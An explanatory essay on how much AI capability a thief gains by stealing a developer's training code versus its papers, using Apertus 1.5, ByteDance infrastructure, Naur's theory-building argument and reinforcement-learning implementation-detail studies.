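# Source code and internal tools as carriers of AI know-how: what a thief of a developer's codebase gains

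## What an AI developer's internal code contains

Developers of large language models write a lot of software to collect text from the web, spread training over thousands of chips, restart the work when a chip fails, and score the finished model. They publish papers about some of this work but keep most of the code private. Would an outsider gain more capability by copying a developer's code or its papers and research notes?

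A paper explains an idea in terms that a competent reader can apply elsewhere, but it usually leaves out many of the settings that made the idea work. Code has to contain those settings because the program would not run without them, but it often doesn't include the reasons for choosing them.

### One model, fourteen repositories

Outsiders rarely see such code. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of them, the developer had published the model but little of the material behind it. By the audit's criteria, 23 of those 27 disclosed the size of the training data, six disclosed the techniques for processing it, and none gave access to the training code.

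Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, is an exception. It comes from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The project's report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), lists fourteen main code repositories, all public. Some are modified copies of other people's open software, so part of what a thief would find in a codebase like this is already free to download. Apertus is not a frontier model, and a frontier company's codebase is surely larger, but it has to do the same jobs. The Swiss team also documented far more than most developers do, so its report includes many of the decisions described below, which other developers would record only in their code.

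### From web text to a training run

Work starts with the data pipeline, the programs that collect, filter, deduplicate and mix the data. The Apertus pipeline drops pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, then removes personal information and toxic text. In the multilingual part of the corpus, a small model called a classifier then rates the remaining documents for quality, and the pipeline keeps the top 10% in each of the hundred languages with the most text.

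That 10% threshold is easy to state in a paper, but the classifier behind it is harder to guess. The team trained it on examples of good and bad text, taking the bad examples from documents between the 50th and 75th percentile of an earlier quality score. The classifier therefore had to distinguish good text from fluent but useless text, which is harder than spotting obvious junk. Somebody who knew the threshold but trained the classifier on random bad examples would keep a different 10%.

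The training framework is the software that runs training across many chips. It splits the model into pieces that fit on single chips, feeds in the data, and adjusts the model's numbers by a small step after each batch. The learning rate, which changes over the run, sets the size of that step. For Apertus 1.5, it rises from zero to its peak over 4.2 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and stays there for two stages of training. Over a third stage, it falls to a tenth of the peak along a curve of the form 1 − √x, where x is the share of that stage already done. The peak is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the smaller model and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger. A general description such as "we warmed up the learning rate and later decayed it" would be nearly useless to anyone trying to repeat the run.

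Underneath the framework are kernels, small programs that each either carry out one mathematical operation fast on a particular chip or move data between chips. The know-how at this level can be odd. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a library of data-moving kernels for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few out of many sub-networks. *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code reads changing data with a chip instruction meant only for data that never changes, so the chip's documented rules do not guarantee a correct result. An early version was fast but sometimes wrong. The programmers then added one particular modifier to the instruction, tested it on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and found the results correct and the speed much better. They guess at why it works and provide a switch to turn it off on other hardware. They also warn that the implementation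 may differ slightly from DeepSeek's own paper on the model.

### Keeping thousands of chips at work

Cluster orchestration software assigns work to the chips and recovers from failures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former Google engineer describes Google's version as the "brain" of its supercomputing data centres. Interruptions are routine at this scale. The second stage of training for the larger Apertus model took 463 hours of running time, and failures and scheduling gaps broke it into 65 separate segments.

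*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the problem. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months. The most common incident, with 19,968 cases, was an error from CUDA, the software layer that drives Nvidia's chips. In another 5,506 cases the job hung, which is worse because there may be no error message and every chip sits idle while engineers look for the cause.

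ByteDance's software follows a rule that an outsider might not think of. When quick checks fail to find the broken machine, the software stops looking for it and compares what the processes on all the machines were doing at the moment of failure. It then removes the whole group of machines that looks suspicious, including the healthy ones. This wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of machines idle. *Belayer* (2026), a system for a later phase of training, has a similar rule for single chips. If a process fails and its standby replacement soon fails too, the software treats the chip as faulty, excludes it, continues with the rest and alerts a human. Somebody had to choose how short a time counts as "soon", and that kind of number is kept in a configuration file.

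In the ByteDance count, engineers deliberately stopped a job to change the code or data in 9,582 cases, about 17% of all incidents. The code behind a finished model is therefore often a series of versions, and a thief who copies it on a single day may get code that matches only part of the training run.

### Rewards, tests and records

After this first phase, called pretraining, the model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Developers then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task in which the model acts and earns a reward for success. A grader is the program or model that decides how much reward each attempt earns. For a programming task, the grader can run the model's program against a set of tests. The Apertus team runs these tests in sealed-off sandboxes on ordinary processors, leaving the expensive chips free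 for training.

The Apertus team also used automatic answer checking in the stage before reinforcement learning, when the models learned from example conversations. The checks determined which example problems came with worked reasoning and which with only an answer. An auxiliary version of the smaller model tried each problem eight times. If at least one attempt was right, the problem went into the training data without reasoning. If all eight failed, the team added a reasoning trace that it had verified. Under this rule, 99% of the instruction-following problems went in without reasoning, but only 11.9% of the problems from the biggest mathematics set did. The team tried every number of attempts from one to eight and chose eight because lower numbers filtered out almost none of the mathematics problems.

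An evaluation harness runs tests on a model and scores the results. Small choices in its design can affect scores more than real differences between models do. In one test of diagram understanding, the Apertus harness gave credit only for a bare option letter. EuroVLM, a rival model, answered in full sentences about three quarters of the time and scored 15.8. When Xu and colleagues rescored the same answers with a rule that accepted sentences, EuroVLM scored 64.3. A developer with the wrong rule in its harness could discard a good model or spend weeks fixing a weakness that does not exist. Code also handles the last step before release, in which every Apertus candidate has to pass about 65 automatic compatibility checks.

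All of these programs leave records. Configuration files hold the settings of each run, and experiment logs hold what happened during it. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of language models, gives an idea of how much a complete record contains. Its developers released the configuration of every run in their paper, the order of the training data, and 386 saved states from which anyone can resume training.

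Logs matter because they record failures. The Apertus team discarded its first attempt at the first training stage for the smaller model. It had doubled the peak learning rate because small-scale experiments favoured the higher value, but the advantage did not carry over to the full run. The launch scripts had also omitted the English quality-web, mathematics and code data, because the corpus was spread across personal directories with no single list. Someone who copied only the final configuration would see a peak of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ but would not know that a run with double that value had failed. Even with the logs, it would take some care to separate the effects of the two mistakes, since both occurred in the same run.

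An AI developer's internal code can be disorganized. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former OpenAI engineer, describes one giant repository, mostly in Python, with no repository-wide style guide. It contains both libraries written by ten-year Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from their PhDs, and the engineer came across perhaps half a dozen separate libraries for jobs such as queue management. Most ideas there begin as small experiments and move into a bigger run if the results look promising. A thief would get the dead ends along with the promising experiments, often without labels to tell them apart.

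### Code, weights and insights

Researchers who study technology distinguish between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is know-how that someone has recorded in a form others can copy, such as a paper, a note or a program. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

Know-how that engineers carry in their heads can later be written into code. During the Apertus project, training on 256 nodes (a node is one computer in the cluster) suddenly slowed by roughly a factor of ten, but only after a restart from a saved state. Engineers at CSCS diagnosed the problem faster because they had seen a similar one while training the previous model. They traced it to a limit in the network software, added the fix to the centre's shared software and documented it publicly, but most of their sense of where to look when a run slows for no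 visible reason probably remains unwritten.

Source code is codified knowledge by definition, since anyone can copy the file. But much of it records the results of tacit judgement without the judgement itself. For example, anyone with the code can reuse DeepSeek's modifier, but copying it doesn't give them the instinct that led DeepSeek to try it.

Code also differs from model weights, the numbers that a model has learned. The weights of the larger Apertus model fill about 132 gigabytes, and a thief who has them, suitable chips and free software can run the model the same day. Weights reveal little about how to train the next model. Training code contains a good part of the training method, but it produces nothing until its holder adds chips, data, staff and surrounding software, which economists call complementary assets. Even though Apertus 1.5 started from an existing model, its main training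 runs took roughly 2 million chip-hours.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), puts the length of such insights at anything from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Apertus's use of mediocre text, rather than junk, as the bad examples for its quality classifier is at the small end. A skilled engineer who overheard a one-sentence description of that technique would hardly need the repository, but no such description could replace ByteDance's recovery software.

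### Four things an outsider might obtain

The most practical measure of "more capability" is time saved: the time a recipient would need to reach a result unaided, minus the time needed with the stolen item. The recipient might have any of four things, and one setting, the Apertus learning rate, illustrates how they differ.

- A paper is written for strangers, and its authors choose what goes in. Xu and colleagues print both peak values and own up to the failed run. Many developers would print neither.
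- Internal notes include design documents, write-ups of experiments and chat messages. The reasons are more likely to be here, for instance the comparison of several peak values that led the team to double the rate for the larger model. At OpenAI most such notes would be in the messaging service Slack, on which, by the former engineer's account, everything there runs.
- The code and its configuration files hold the exact value, in place, next to every other setting that it has to work with. Experiment logs fall somewhere between code and notes.
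- People who sat through the failed run can recognise the same trouble on a different cluster and answer questions that nobody thought to write down. An outsider gets this by hiring them.

A real theft would rarely fit under just one of these headings. DeepSeek's repository contains its kernels, and its README briefly describes how the programmers found their trick, so anyone who copied the code would also get a research note.

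## Theory: how much of its authors' understanding a program can carry

The best-known argument that source code cannot carry its authors' understanding is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. He argued that programmers mainly produce knowledge in their own heads, and that the program text is a secondary product. If he was right, someone who steals a codebase gets the less valuable part.

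### Naur's argument

Naur reasoned as follows:

- The world that a program serves keeps changing, so programmers have to keep changing the program.
- To change it well, they need what he calls a theory of the program.
- Nobody can write such a theory down completely.
- Newcomers therefore can't get the theory from the files. They have to work closely with people who already have it.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A student who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration, but also sees how the law applies to pendulums and planets and recognises other cases like them. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this sense of likeness, just as none could capture how people recognise a face or a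 tune, so he believed that nobody could write the theory down.

A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond its documentation. They can explain which part of the real-world task each piece of the program deals with and why each piece is the way it is. They can also respond sensibly to a requested change, because they see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.

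Naur's main evidence comes from a compiler project. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and Group B decided to start from it when they had to write a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language and a different computer. B received A's annotated source code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. The project succeeded, but in several major cases B's programmers proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, even though the existing structure, which the documentation discussed at length, already offered a simple solution. A's programmers spotted the problem instantly each time. Later, other programmers took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

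Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A new team could revive it only by rebuilding that theory, which he called "strictly impossible" from the documentation alone. He advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the program.

### Running a program and changing it

All of this concerns changing a program, but a thief might only want to run one, and Naur accepted that a dead program can still produce useful results.

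A thief who has copied the code, configuration and data behind an 8-billion-parameter model can rerun the training job unchanged without any of Naur's three abilities, provided that the chips and system software match the original ones. If the thief wants a 70-billion-parameter model instead, he has to decide which settings to change and by how much. In the Apertus project, the peak learning rate for the larger model was less than a fifth of the rate for the smaller one, and he could not learn that from the smaller model's configuration file.

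Rerunning a job is of limited use, though, because at best it gives the thief roughly the model the developer already has, after she has paid for all the computing time. She could have got that model by stealing the weights. Training code is mainly worth stealing for what the weights don't offer, such as the ability to train a larger model or one with a different design. Naur's argument therefore applies to the more valuable uses of stolen code, but not to the simplest one. Some uses fall in between, such as running an unchanged data pipeline on newer web pages, which probably takes little theory.

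A thief may not need the theory to make changes. Naur himself says that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behaviour. Changes that ignore the theory do damage as they accumulate over the years. This matters to an organisation that maintains a compiler for a decade, but a thief who wants one larger model this year can tolerate a badly designed patch.

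A bad change to training code may cause no visible failure. A broken compiler tends to fail its tests, but a training run with a poorly chosen learning rate can go on for weeks and produce a somewhat worse model. A thief with nothing to compare the model with might never find out that it is worse.

The compiler story also only weakly supports the claim that nobody can write the theory down, because the knowledge that group B lacked was in the documentation. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics infers that B had access to the same information as A but didn't know which parts were relevant. On this view, a program carries some of its theory, and its authors could arrange the code and documents to carry more. The computer scientist Donald Knuth held a similar view. Burke (2026) explains in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* that Knuth designed "literate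 programming", which interleaves code with an essay about it, because he thought good prose could convey a program's theory.

But this claim is about what authors could write down, and they often write down less. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, says that teams best record the reasons for a decision when they make it, and that recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. It makes little difference to a thief whether the missing reasons could have been written down.

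### Can strangers revive a dead program?

Open-source projects offer a rough test of Naur's claim about program death, since their code stays public after the authors leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 315 of them, all the core developers had left. New core developers took over 128 of those (41%), usually one per project, and people who had never contributed before the departure helped revive about half of the 128. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including much less popular ones. About 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those attracted a new core developer.

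The low survival rates are weak evidence about theory, since many of these projects may have died because nobody wanted them. The successes are more informative. Avelino and colleagues asked the new maintainers what obstacles they had faced. Of the 27 who answered, seven cited lack of time, five lack of access to the main repository, and three lack of experience. None of the reported categories was an inability to understand the code.

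However, few of these projects were revived from text alone. Twelve of 29 respondents credited the project's friendly and active owners or members, and in 52% of the revived projects, all the new core developers had contributed before. The surviving projects were also small, with a median of 54 files when their core teams left. "Strictly impossible" looks too strong for a program of that size, but a codebase for training large models would be a much harder case.

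### What kinds of tacit knowledge fit into a file

Naur treats a programmer's understanding as one thing. The sociologist Harry Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- **Relational:** things that people could describe if somebody made the effort.
- **Somatic:** things that our bodies can do but that we can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
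- **Collective:** knowledge that belongs to a society, such as the rules for using its language.

Code is best at holding relational knowledge. Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that this kind stays tacit for ordinary reasons: someone is keeping it secret, or doesn't realise that you need to know it. A developer might leave a setting out of a paper for either reason, but the configuration file still has to contain it.

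Somatic knowledge hardly comes up, because training a model isn't a bodily skill. Collective knowledge is harder to put into a file. Collins argues that machines can do much of a master baker's work but can't judge how imperfect a loaf may be and still be acceptable. AI developers make a similar judgment when they decide what counts as a good answer. A grader contains their past decisions as fixed rules, but a thief who copies it doesn't gain the ability to notice when a rule has gone wrong. For instance, people had to notice that the Apertus harness had scored EuroVLM unfairly.

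A language-model grader may hold more of this collective knowledge, since it learned from text that a whole society wrote. Collins's division doesn't rule that out, because he says only that he can't foresee anyone making collective knowledge explicit by small steps from what we know now.

Collins's early fieldwork shows how a copied object can carry a detail that its builders don't understand. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser that American laboratories had already built. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of his work, retells the story. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone. The lasers were tricky partly because the electrical properties of a wire called the top lead mattered, and the lead had to be short. Some builders didn't know this but copied existing designs that had short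 leads.

According to the critique, this can't be a case of tacit knowledge if nobody had the knowledge. That may be right, but a thief only needs the lead to be short, whether or not anyone knows why that matters.

Source code works the same way. Working code carries the details it depends on, even if nobody knows they matter, but it doesn't show which ones matter or why. A thief's copy of DeepSeek's kernel would run correctly on the same chips, though even DeepSeek's programmers could only guess why their modifier works. Unlike a laser, code can also be copied exactly.

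A thief who reruns the job therefore inherits every short lead in the codebase, but one who changes the model size has a harder time, because he can't tell by looking which settings matter and which are arbitrary. If the configuration had 200 settings, he would need 200 runs to vary each one separately and 19,900 to vary every pair. Small runs would take less compute but might mislead him, as they misled the Apertus team about its learning rate. He also lacks the help of an experienced engineer from the original project, who could dismiss most of the 200 settings at a glance.

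### When AI agents write the code

Naur assumed that a program's authors would remember it. Martin Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, replies that coding agents don't. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code in a loop, and it retains nothing between sessions. The theory of the program therefore has to be stored outside the agent, and Monperrus argues that most of it is in the code.

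He distinguishes two ways that knowledge gets into a program. Programmers can encode what someone has already written down, such as a textbook equation, or they can run an experiment and write the result into the program. ATLAS, a linear algebra library, runs such experiments automatically. When someone installs it, it times many versions of each operation on their machine and keeps the fastest. The result holds only for that machine, so a thief with different chips could not rely on it.

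In the logs of his own coding agents, Monperrus found that at least 28% of the lines the agents wrote into saved files belonged to edits containing something they had learned by running a program. The figure covers only the sessions he could analyse this way. A thief would find this knowledge the hardest to get elsewhere. Some of the rest came from the model's general knowledge, which a thief with access to the same model already has.

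The reply shows that more of the theory has to be in files when agents do the work, but not that all of it is. Monperrus concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice are not executable. Authors can put them in comments, but no test checks whether a comment is true. His argument also leaves out the person instructing the agents. In every session that was Monperrus himself, who could remember the project from one day to the next.

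Burke agrees that the model learns nothing during a session but draws the opposite conclusion, that the programmer has to carry the whole theory. But Burke then presents a programming environment that keeps prose, code and tests together in one file, partly so that names and explanations can hold some of the theory. The two seem to disagree mostly about how much of the theory a file can hold.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, takes a position between them. He thinks agents do build theories, because their logs are full of hypotheses about the system that they test and revise, but they have to start again in every session. He also thinks Naur overstated the case for rewriting large programs from scratch. If Goedecke is right, a thief's agents begin each session in the same position as the owner's, except that the owner is there to correct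 them. That correction could matter a lot. Goedecke roughly estimates that only about 10% of what his agents produce ends up in his work, and he rejects most of the rest because it doesn't fit his mental model of the system. How well agents handle unfamiliar code when nobody can correct them has to be measured.

The owner may lack the theory too. Storey describes a team of students who built software quickly with AI, but by week eight simple changes broke things and nobody could explain the design. Working programmers also report adopting AI-written code without fully understanding it, according to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026). The gap in understanding between thief and owner could therefore narrow because the owner knows less, even if the code carries no more of the theory than before.

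Agents also leave records that people don't. About a quarter of the lines of code that Monperrus's agents wrote were in programs that they ran once to find something out and never saved. A thief who copies the repository gets some of the answers but none of these experiments. The session logs contain both, so they may hold many of the reasons that a human programmer would have kept in their head. Guided tours of a codebase could be just as revealing. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool for writing them, in which AI suggests stops and people decide what matters and explain it. A thief with a good set of tours would have some of the sense of relevance that group B lacked.

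### Time saved and complementary assets

The time a thief saves by using a stolen item, rather than working unaided, depends heavily on complementary assets such as chips and data.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a company would need 12 months to write and debug its own training software, but only 2 months to get a stolen codebase working. Its chips arrive after *c* months, and it can do all the software work while it waits. Training starts when both the software and the chips are ready, so the theft saves

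max(12, *c*) − max(2, *c*) months.

The company saves 10 months if the chips are already there, but nothing if they take a year or more to arrive, because it would have finished its own software by then.

In practice, some of the work needs the chips, since engineers find many settings only by running large jobs. Suppose 4 of the 12 months of work without the stolen code need the chips, and 1 of the 2 months with it. The stolen code then saves (max(8, *c*) + 4) − (max(1, *c*) + 1) months.

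| Chips arrive after | Months saved if all software work can go on during the wait | Months saved if some of it needs the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 6 | 5 |
| 12 months | 0 | 3 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

Know-how from running large jobs keeps some value even if the chips arrive late. If they never arrive, the company can't train the model even with the stolen code.

The stolen code may also fit the thief's chips badly. If adapting it took 12 months instead of 2, the thief would do no better than by starting from scratch, which is what Naur advised. A thief who spent six months finding this out before starting over would have lost time.

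The time a thief saves also depends on how long they would take to build the program without the stolen code, which depends on how much everyone already knows. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, gave Anthropic's Claude Code a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. Claude Code built the agent, which then built another from the same specification. Stealing the source code of such a program would therefore save almost no time.

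At the other extreme, Russian physicists measured how long a small sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating, and nobody in the West repeated their result for about twenty years. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. Such gaps can close without any theft. Collins notes more generally that as difficult procedures become routine, scientists come to recognise things they had been doing without realising it, and can then pass them on without meeting in person. A trick that would save a thief ten months today may save nothing once somebody else has worked it out and published it.

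## Controlled experiments on details that papers leave out

Code has to contain many settings that papers omit, but a thief gains from them only if they change the results. Reinforcement learning researchers have been measuring the effects of such settings since at least 2017. They keep a published algorithm fixed, change something in the code that the paper doesn't mention, train again and compare the scores.

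Most of the early experiments used simulated robots. A small neural network, called the policy, takes the robot's position and speed as input and assigns a probability to each possible action. It receives a reward when the robot moves well. Training such a network takes little compute, so researchers could do thousands of training runs, which isn't feasible with a large language model.

### One algorithm in three codebases

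*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared three public implementations of the same algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), using the same settings. On HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged figure learns to run, the code from TRPO's original authors scored 1,939, the rllab library's code scored 834, and OpenAI's code scored 205. On Hopper, a one-legged task, OpenAI's code scored highest, with 2,828.

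Each score averages only five runs, and luck matters a lot in these tasks. When Henderson and colleagues ran a single configuration ten times and split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly. Still, the gap between 1,939 and 205 is about six times its standard error, so luck probably doesn't explain it. *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) notes that Henderson and colleagues didn't trace which lines of code were responsible for the gap.

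### Where PPO's advantage came from

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the effects of details that papers leave out for TRPO and its successor PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017.

Both algorithms let the policy act for a while, work out how much better or worse each action turned out than expected (its advantage, A), and then make the better actions more likely. The danger is taking too large a step, because data from the old policy reveals little about a very different one. TRPO limits how far the action probabilities can move on average, and solves a costly optimization problem at each step to stay within the limit. PPO uses a cheaper rule called clipping. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of

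min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, PPO gains nothing by raising a good action's probability more than 20% in one round.

Engstrom and colleagues found nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code that the paper left out or barely described:

- **Rewards:** the code divides them by a running measure of their spread and cuts off extreme values.
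- **Observations:** it rescales them to mean zero and variance one, and again cuts off extremes.
- **Networks:** it uses a special scheme for the random starting weights, and a particular function (tanh) between layers.
- **Value predictions:** a second network predicts future reward, and the code limits how far its predictions can move in one update.
- **Step size:** on some tasks the learning rate shrinks during the run, and the code caps the total size of each update.

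None of these is specific to PPO, so the team could add them to TRPO or remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 policies for each score below.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with additions | PPO without additions | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Hopper, PPO beat TRPO by 470 points, but by only 99 without the additions, so the additions account for about 80% of PPO's advantage. The same calculation gives 60% on Humanoid and 100% on Walker2d.

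The two middle columns are the most relevant to theft. Someone with the older algorithm, TRPO, and the additions would have done better on all three tasks than someone who built PPO from its central idea alone. The comparison slightly favors TRPO, because the team searched for the combination of additions that suited it best.

### Choices that help, hurt or do nothing

Google researchers ran a much larger test for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020). They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 policies with it. They varied small groups of related choices and kept the rest at values known to work, because almost none of the policies learned when they picked every choice at random.

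Starting the policy's last layer with smaller random weights, a choice that papers rarely mention, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, one of the biggest effects found. Other choices in the standard code made little difference, and PPO's limit on value predictions, which is in the code but not in the paper, lowered scores at every setting tested. A thief who copied that code would have copied this harmful choice along with the useful ones.

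*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), a post on the ICLR Blog Track by Huang and colleagues, lists the details someone has to match to reproduce OpenAI's results. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari games, nine to robotics, five to networks with memory and one to a special type of action. One of the 37 is the value of a small constant in Adam, the standard routine for updating a network's weights. OpenAI's code set it to 10⁻⁵, while the defaults in two popular libraries were 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. OpenAI's paper didn't mention the value, and its program didn't offer it as a setting.

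Even the official code didn't guarantee consistent results, because OpenAI kept revising it. On the Atari game Breakout, the original version scored 274.8, a 2018 version 114.26, and the last version about 409. Libraries that closely matched the last version got similar scores, while scores from other libraries varied more.

### Reproducing DeepSeek's result

A similar gap appeared with language models in early 2025. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to 47 points on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University used the same algorithm on the same model and got 30. In *DAPO*, the team (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that DeepSeek's report may have omitted critical details.

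The algorithm, GRPO, is a relative of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and a grader marks them right or wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Yu and colleagues added five changes, one on top of another:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off for length | 36 |
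| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, rather than every answer | 42 |
| Drop questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The clipping change matters because a 20% limit is much tighter for rare tokens than for common ones. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in a round, while one at 90% could rise to 108%, so the limit never holds it back. This makes it hard for training to make unusual lines of reasoning more common. If each round stopped exactly at the limit, a token would need 22 rounds to climb from 1% to 50% under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

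The last change, which gave the largest gain, was to keep drawing new questions until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers. If all 16 answers to a question are right, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens to more questions as training goes on.

The ByteDance team found changes that worked, but DeepSeek may have used others, so the table doesn't show what DeepSeek did. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the team added the changes, and the team had prepared its own set of 17,000 problems.

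The ByteDance team published in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's report, so DeepSeek's code would have saved them at most two months on this result. However, ByteDance already had a training framework, chips and experienced staff, and a weaker team could have taken much longer.

### A worked example: two programs that disagree

Language-model developers usually generate a model's answers with one program and train the model on them with another, because each job needs different optimisations. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs give the same token different probabilities even with the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers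 first.

Papers describe the algorithm and seldom the order of additions. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated the effect. The researchers wrote VeXact, a program for generating answers whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, and compared it with vLLM, a popular program whose probabilities don't. They used REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. The choice of vLLM affects the update as follows:

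1. vLLM writes an answer, drawing each token with some probability *q*.
2. The training program computes its own probability *p* for the same token. The two are usually almost equal, but not always. In a different model's training run, *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with *q* above 0.4 and *p* as low as 0.01, while the other tokens in the same sequence differed by about 0.001.
3. REINFORCE makes every token in a good answer more likely and every token in a bad answer less likely. The calculation is correct only if tokens turn up as often as the training program expects. This token turns up 40 times in 100 instead of once, so it has 40 times too much influence. The right weight would be *p*/*q* = 0.025, but the program uses 1.
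4. The update then changes the training program's probabilities in ways that may not carry over to vLLM. In a separate test on a small model, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction during the first ten steps. With VeXact, none did.
5. The errors build up over hundreds of steps.

The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 chips twice, once with vLLM and once with VeXact. Both runs used REINFORCE, so a paper that named only the algorithm would not distinguish them. With vLLM, the model improved until step 280, and then its reward on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached 0.534.

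This was one pair of runs, so the difference could be due to luck, as Henderson warned. The team also ran a similar comparison on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, and VeXact was more stable each time.

Developers can reduce the mismatch between training and inference in several ways. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, propose switching to FP16, a 16-bit number format that rounds about eight times more finely than the usual one but covers a smaller range. The switch changes one word in a configuration file. Converting an answer to text and back can also cause mismatch, because it can split the answer into different tokens. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), passing the original token numbers to the trainer fixes this.

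Teams can also keep the mismatch and correct for it by weighting tokens by *p*/*q* up to a cap and discarding answers where the two programs disagree too much. In the VeXact experiments, combining these two corrections came close to an exact match. But the researchers say the choice of thresholds is largely ad hoc when a developer has no exact version to compare against. The stolen code would contain the developer's thresholds, but they might not suit the thief's chips and software.

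Pretraining results can also depend on the codebase, although the effect is much smaller in the one example here. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) compares a small GPT-2 model trained in a new framework with one trained in an established framework. Their losses (a measure of how badly they predict text) differed by 0.0608, about 6% in perplexity. Two runs in the established framework on different machines differed by only 0.0035.

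### What it costs to find the missing details

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) tested design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model. Each initial test took 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours. They then combined the best choices and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 chip-hours each. The whole study took over 400,000 chip-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). That is about 17 days on 1,000 chips, or about a fifth of the chip-hours used in the main Apertus runs. A large company could easily afford a study of this size, but most universities could not.

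Cheap tests can also give the wrong answer. Khatri and colleagues model the reward after *C* chip-hours as

*r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *r*₀ is the starting reward, *A* is the ceiling, *B* controls how steeply the reward rises, and *C*mid is the point at which the model has made half its total gain. More computing can make up for a slow start but not for a low ceiling.

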